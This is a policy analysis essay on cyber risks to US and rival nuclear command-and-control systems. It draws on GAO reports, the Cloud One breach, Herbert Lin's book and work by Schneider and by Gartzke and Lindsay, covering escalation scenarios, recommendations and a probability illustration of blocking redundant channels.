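GAO's recent findings on nuclear forces suggest that old equipment will remain in use for longer than planned. *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (Scanlon, 2026) reported in February on GAO's concerns about the Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III missile. GAO's annual weapons review, released around the start of July, found that Sentinel still had serious cost, schedule and design problems, according to ExchangeMonitor's *GAO: Nuclear modernization programs show mixed progress* (2026). Neither finding measures how well NC3 would withstand a cyber attack.

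A breach that came to light in November showed that large military networks remain vulnerable. Hackers had broken into Cloud One, the Air Force's main cloud computing platform, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026). One source said the hackers had exploited a software flaw to reach the controls that administrators use to manage the platform. Reuters could not establish who they were, how far they had got or whether they had stolen anything.

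Cloud One hosts many applications, including one that combines air-defense radar data from across North America and another that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 sites. Reuters did not report that the hackers had tampered with either, and it did not mention any nuclear command system. No link between the breach and NC3 is publicly known.

The episode resembles what GAO described in 2018. In 2023 Cloud One's managers claimed a "100% success rate" against intrusion attempts, much as programme officials had told GAO that their weapons were secure. After the discovery, a block on updates prevented Air Force staff from fixing newly disclosed flaws in applications already running on the platform.

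On 12 January 2026, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) gave notice of an audit of how effectively the Pentagon has reduced cyber security risks to "high-risk" NC3 systems. The audit, now under way, comes closer to the central question than anything GAO has published, because it concerns nuclear command specifically and covers whether the protective measures work. The announcement does not name the systems, commit the office to new break-in tests or give a completion date. The office does not appear to have published any results, and much of what it finds may remain classified.

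## What does Herbert Lin argue, and does it hold for attacks on other states' systems?

The Defense Science Board and GAO mostly examined how secure American systems were. In his book *Cyber Threats and Nuclear Weapons* (2021), Lin asks why new systems tend to become less secure, and blames much of this on demands that they do more than the systems they replace. He also argues that a cyber attack could lead to a nuclear war that neither side wanted. His article in the Texas National Security Review that year, *Cyber Risk Across the U.S. Nuclear Enterprise*, makes the same case more briefly. Both works concentrate on the United States, but much of the reasoning applies to any nuclear state. This does not mean the United States could rely on disabling another state's nuclear command.

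### Why Lin looks beyond nuclear command

In a Q&A with the Hoover Institution, where he is a fellow, Lin said he wrote the book because he had found very little about how cyber threats affect the nuclear enterprise as a whole. An attacker could stop an American nuclear strike without interfering with the President's order, for example by making an aircraft's computers restart repeatedly so that it cannot take off. Lin cites a 2016 press report that only one of six F-35s could take off during a test. The F-35, which is due to carry nuclear bombs for NATO, needs at least 8 million lines of code. Even a slight change to a program might make a stealth aircraft easier to see on radar or a submarine noisier.

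The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, so scientists now judge the reliability of its warheads largely through computer simulations. An insider could alter the simulation programs as well as the test data. Lin considers the Energy Department's security "pretty good" and apparently stronger than the Defense Department's. GAO's review a year later only partly supports this, since it found no overall plan for securing the equipment in warhead factories.

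Some of these weaknesses are more dangerous than others, since a false warning could start a war but a fault in one bomber disables only that aircraft. Lin recognises that his concerns apply most strongly to NC3.

### Why more functions mean more weaknesses

A new function adds code and connections that could contain flaws. It may also interact badly with something that worked before, so testers have more combinations to check. Lin cites the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare's remark that designers can make software so simple that it obviously has no deficiencies, or so complicated that it has no obvious ones. Lin accepts that better programming tools can offset the added complexity for a time, but he expects the demand for new functions to catch up.

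Few users also argue for security, because it makes systems slower and more awkward to use. People trying to do their jobs well find ways around it.

Lin's example is a bomber already on its way to a target. Commanders would like to send it a new target and hear back about what it has seen. He suggests a basic nuclear command system might do without both capabilities. He would keep the sensors that prevent a weapon from exploding until it has experienced the physical conditions of a real delivery. These sensors also add complexity, but they prevent accidents.

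Lin's argument describes a tendency with exceptions. A second communication route makes a system more complicated, but it also gives orders another way to get through. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider (2026) argues that a network's layout largely determines how well it survives an attack. A network with a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control but may collapse if it loses one, while a network with many small hubs and several paths between them is harder to disable. By this reasoning, the system that best resists cyber attack would have many redundant paths and be separate from conventional forces, but it would also be the most expensive and least efficient.

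Lin helped get Schneider's article published, and their advice is partly compatible. Like Schneider, he wants a separate backup for NC3, which would mean more equipment. He objects to extra tasks, but a backup that only carries essential orders adds few of those.

### How entanglement could lead to escalation

Entanglement is the use of the same systems for nuclear and conventional missions. American early-warning satellites, for example, can detect both intercontinental missiles and the shorter-range missiles used in conventional wars. Sharing them saves money and gives commanders better information.

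In one of Lin's scenarios, Russia or China is fighting a conventional war with the United States and launches a cyber attack to weaken American conventional forces. The attacker may not realise that the system it has hit also provides warning of nuclear attack. Washington may conclude that a nuclear strike is coming, and it now has less information with which to check.

Other states could also misread an American attack on their systems. Schneider cites the nuclear scholar James Acton, who argues that both sides in a war between the United States and Russia or China would have strong incentives to attack each other's dual-use command systems. An American operation against Chinese air defenses could therefore alarm Chinese leaders if the same network also served nuclear forces. This part of Lin's argument applies most easily to other states because the attack does not have to work very well,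 as long as the victim notices it and misjudges its purpose.

It is uncertain how likely such a misjudgement is. Schneider reviews studies of past cyber operations, war games and surveys, which generally find that cyber operations do not make crises more violent. People also appear to be very cautious about nuclear false alarms. These findings are a reason to doubt the more dramatic predictions, though leaders might react differently to an attack that seemed to threaten their nuclear forces. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), who study the question experimentally, observe in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* that researchers largely agree that cyber threats create dangerous incentives but cannot yet say whether some paths to nuclear use are more likely than others.

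### The announced malware

Lin describes a scenario in which an attacker, during a crisis, gives the victim clues to a few infected missiles and claims that there are many more. The attacker would have infected the missiles in peacetime by getting malicious software or altered hardware into parts from the victim's suppliers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the victim has 400 missiles, the clues lead to four, and the attacker claims to have infected 300. The four prove that the attacker got into the supply chain, but they neither prove nor rule out the other 296 infections. If all four contain the same part, the technicians know where to look next. But if they examine a fifth missile and find nothing, that may only mean that the code is better hidden. They may also have to take missiles out of service to inspect them, which would shrink the force during the crisis.

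The victim's leaders could then dismiss the claim, at the risk of finding out in a war that it was true. They could make concessions. They could also put their remaining forces on higher alert, which might convince the attacker that a strike was coming. Lin does not predict which they would choose. He strongly emphasizes the psychology of the people involved, and different leaders might respond differently to the same four missiles.

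The plan has weaknesses for the attacker, who must give up some hidden access and cannot be sure that the clues will not expose the rest. The threat is also weaker against a country with several kinds of nuclear weapon from different suppliers. If the infected missiles were all land-based, American leaders could still rely on submarines, unless they came to suspect those as well.

### Lin's recommendations and a reviewer's doubts

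Most of Lin's recommendations involve giving something up. The main ones, from his article and Lin's 2021 slides, are as follows.

| Recommendation | Purpose | Cost or difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Decide the minimum that NC3 must do, and build an independent backup that does only that | Keep a simple system available if the main one fails | Commanders must forgo some functions |
| Let Strategic Command fund what NC3 needs | Stop the armed services from putting conventional needs first | The services would lose some control over purchases |
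| Run old and new systems side by side for years | Catch errors in equipment that has no track record | More staff and money |
| Have operators behave as if an intruder were already inside | Limit the damage from an undetected breach | Slower, less convenient work |
| Keep people able to do essential tasks by hand, such as planning the refuelling of bombers in flight | Check the computers' results and take over if they fail | Engineers must design for manual control |
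| Give up launch on warning | Allow more time to check whether an attack is real | Some loss of deterrence |

Lin also wants red teams to have as much freedom as a determined state would have. He once watched an Army exercise in which the opposing force was supposed to choose its own tactics, but its red team told him that its cyber attacks were tightly restricted. He would send test results to the officials who oversee a programme as well as to its managers, because the managers have reasons to neglect bad news about security.

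The most disputed recommendation concerns launch on warning, the option of firing land-based missiles before incoming weapons can destroy them. This option leaves leaders only minutes to decide whether a warning is genuine. Lin argues that false data from a cyber failure is more likely than a deliberate nuclear attack, so the extra time leaders would have without it would be worth some loss of deterrence.

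Anna Miskelley questions this in American University's *Book Review*, arguing that a rival might be more tempted to strike first if it thought American missiles would wait in their silos. She also points out that none of 32 American nuclear weapons accidents led to an accidental detonation or a war. That record is reassuring about the handling of weapons but weak evidence about launch on warning, where the danger is a deliberate order based on false information. It also comes from the old system, and Lin's point is that the new one will have no such record.

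Miskelley also warns that officials may not accept fewer functions for the sake of security when NC3 has gone decades without a disaster, and that some of Lin's larger changes, such as separating nuclear from conventional forces, look politically infeasible. Miskelley adds that Lin could have put more emphasis on how security preserves functions, since a compromised system may be unable to perform them at all. Lin himself is not optimistic about reform. He writes that the field has a history of people issuing reports that others ignore.

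Lin also does not think that threats of punishment can fill the gap. When the Hoover Institution asked how the United States could deter attacks on its nuclear systems, he answered that "nobody knows". He was also sceptical about using AI in high-stakes systems, because nobody could predict when it would fail or explain why it had. AI has become much more capable since then, but that does not mean anyone can explain its failures. Schneider argued in 2026 that AI could help a warning network cope with the loss of some sensors, but that if operators do not understand how the AI reaches its results, a small manipulation of the data could make them distrust the whole system.

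### Are rivals' systems any safer?

In 2013 the Defense Science Board wrote that the United States could not be confident its critical computer systems would work under attack from a top-tier opponent. It added that this was "also true for others", including allies and rivals. This is plausible because other countries face the same basic problems with software and suppliers. But the Board made the remark as an aside about information technology in general and offered no evidence about any foreign nuclear system. Even if Russian leaders cannot be sure their command system would survive an American attack, American leaders may be just as unsure that the attack would succeed.

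Lin writes that other countries' nuclear enterprises face many of the same kinds of cyber risk as the US enterprise, but that their risks differ because those countries generally have less sophisticated technology and different forces. If Lin is right about complexity, less sophisticated technology could make these countries safer in some respects, though a small nuclear state may have fewer backups.

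Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, think some countries' NC3 may be easier to compromise than America's, especially in newer nuclear states such as North Korea. They also give two reasons to think the United States would be willing to try. One is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's uranium enrichment equipment. It showed that the United States could get into a guarded foreign nuclear facility, but the target was a fuel plant, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to command.

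The other is a Cold War programme called CANOPY WING, known from documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained. It reportedly included plans to jam Soviet communications just before an attack, destroy command centres and send false orders in computer-simulated voices. The details are sketchy, and the programme relied on electronic warfare and physical strikes. It is evidence that American planners were interested in attacking nuclear command, but it doesn't show that they could have done so.

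American ability is also hard to judge from public sources. The Defense Science Board's *Cyber as a Strategic Capability* (2018) concluded that the United States had fallen behind its competitors in cyberspace, in both thinking and operations. It also found that American operators lacked experience and that the process for approving operations was too slow. The public summary does not discuss attacks on nuclear command, and the full report is classified. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (2019), Lindsay thinks that most nuclear states have some ability to penetrate an adversary's NC3, but that the difficulty of gaining remote access and secret control "cannot be overstated".

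### Why such an attack is hard to store and hard to threaten

The Defense Science Board conceded in 2017 that nobody can store cyber weapons "with confidence that they will work when needed". A missile can sit in a silo for decades and still have a good chance of working, but a cyber weapon depends on the target's software, which the owner may change at any time, perhaps without knowing that this will shut an intruder out. An owner who expects an attack can also make the change at the worst moment for the attacker. The Board therefore wanted a standing team of cyber specialists and intelligence officers who could adapt quickly. Such a team could restore some lost access, but it might need weeks or months, and a nuclear crisis might not last that long.

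Threatening to use the access creates a further problem, which Gartzke and Lindsay explain by comparison with nuclear weapons. A country can display its missiles without making them less destructive, because the other side has no good defense against them. A cyber attack, however, depends on a weakness that the victim does not know about. If Washington told Beijing that it could disable China's nuclear command, Chinese leaders would want proof and might not believe the threat without it. But any proof would help their engineers find and close the weakness. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that it is better to use such capabilities than to threaten to use them.

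Lin's scenario of the infected missiles looks like an exception, since the attacker reveals a few infections and keeps the rest. But it works only if the victim cannot remove the others in time. That is more plausible for hardware built into hundreds of missiles than for a single way into a command network, which the victim might close within hours.

If a state has secretly disabled part of a rival's deterrent, it may see no reason to back down in a crisis, and the rival may not back down either because it does not know it has become weaker. Gartzke and Lindsay consider this more dangerous than an attack the victim discovers, which might at least persuade the victim to compromise.

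Blocking communications would also achieve little by itself. The victim would eventually restore them, and would then expect a nuclear strike. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore doubt that a government would plan such an attack without also planning to destroy the victim's nuclear forces. A threat to interfere with nuclear command would closely resemble a threat of a first strike, and some states have announced how they might respond. A 2022 North Korean law, which Schneider cites, allows nuclear use if the leadership judges that a fatal attack on important strategic targets is "on the horizon".

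### North Korea's missile tests

The closest reported example of an American cyber campaign against another country's nuclear forces is the one against North Korea's missile programme. In March 2017 the New York Times reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on the programme, in the hope of spoiling test launches. Most tests of the Musudan missile failed in 2016. Poor manufacturing and inexperience could also explain those failures, and outsiders cannot tell how many, if any, resulted from sabotage. In 2017 North Korea successfully tested its first intercontinental missiles.

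Even if sabotage caused every failure, this would be evidence about missiles, not NC3, because someone who tampers with a missile's parts does not need to block an order from the country's leader. An attacker who fails during a test campaign can also try again at the next launch, whereas in a war the attack would have to work the first time against every missile that mattered.

### Five channels

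Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country can send a nuclear order through five channels and that an attacker has a 0.8 probability of blocking each one. If the channels are independent, so that blocking one does not make blocking another more likely, the probability of blocking all five is 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. If all five depend on the same component, and the attacker has a 0.8 probability of disabling it, that probability is 0.8.

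A 0.33 probability of losing all five channels is alarming for the defender, because NC3 is supposed to deliver a valid order every time and would fail in one attack out of three. If better security cut the probability of blocking each independent channel to 0.5, the probability of losing all five would fall to about 0.03. If the channels shared a component, adding a sixth would not help until engineers removed the dependence.

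For the attacker, the same 0.33 means a two-in-three chance that at least one channel survives and the order to retaliate gets through. To be 95 percent sure of blocking all five independent channels, the attacker would need about a 99 percent chance of blocking each one. Even an attack on the shared component has a one-in-five chance of failing, which is a terrible risk if failure could mean losing several cities.

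The attacker would not know these numbers, either. It might be unaware of a sixth channel or wrong about the shared component. An attacker who thought it equally likely that the channels were independent or shared a component would put its chance of success at about 0.56. Those odds should discourage a careful government. But Schneider notes that war games suggest having a cyber exploit can make players overconfident, which is especially dangerous when the exploit threatens the other side's ability to retaliate.
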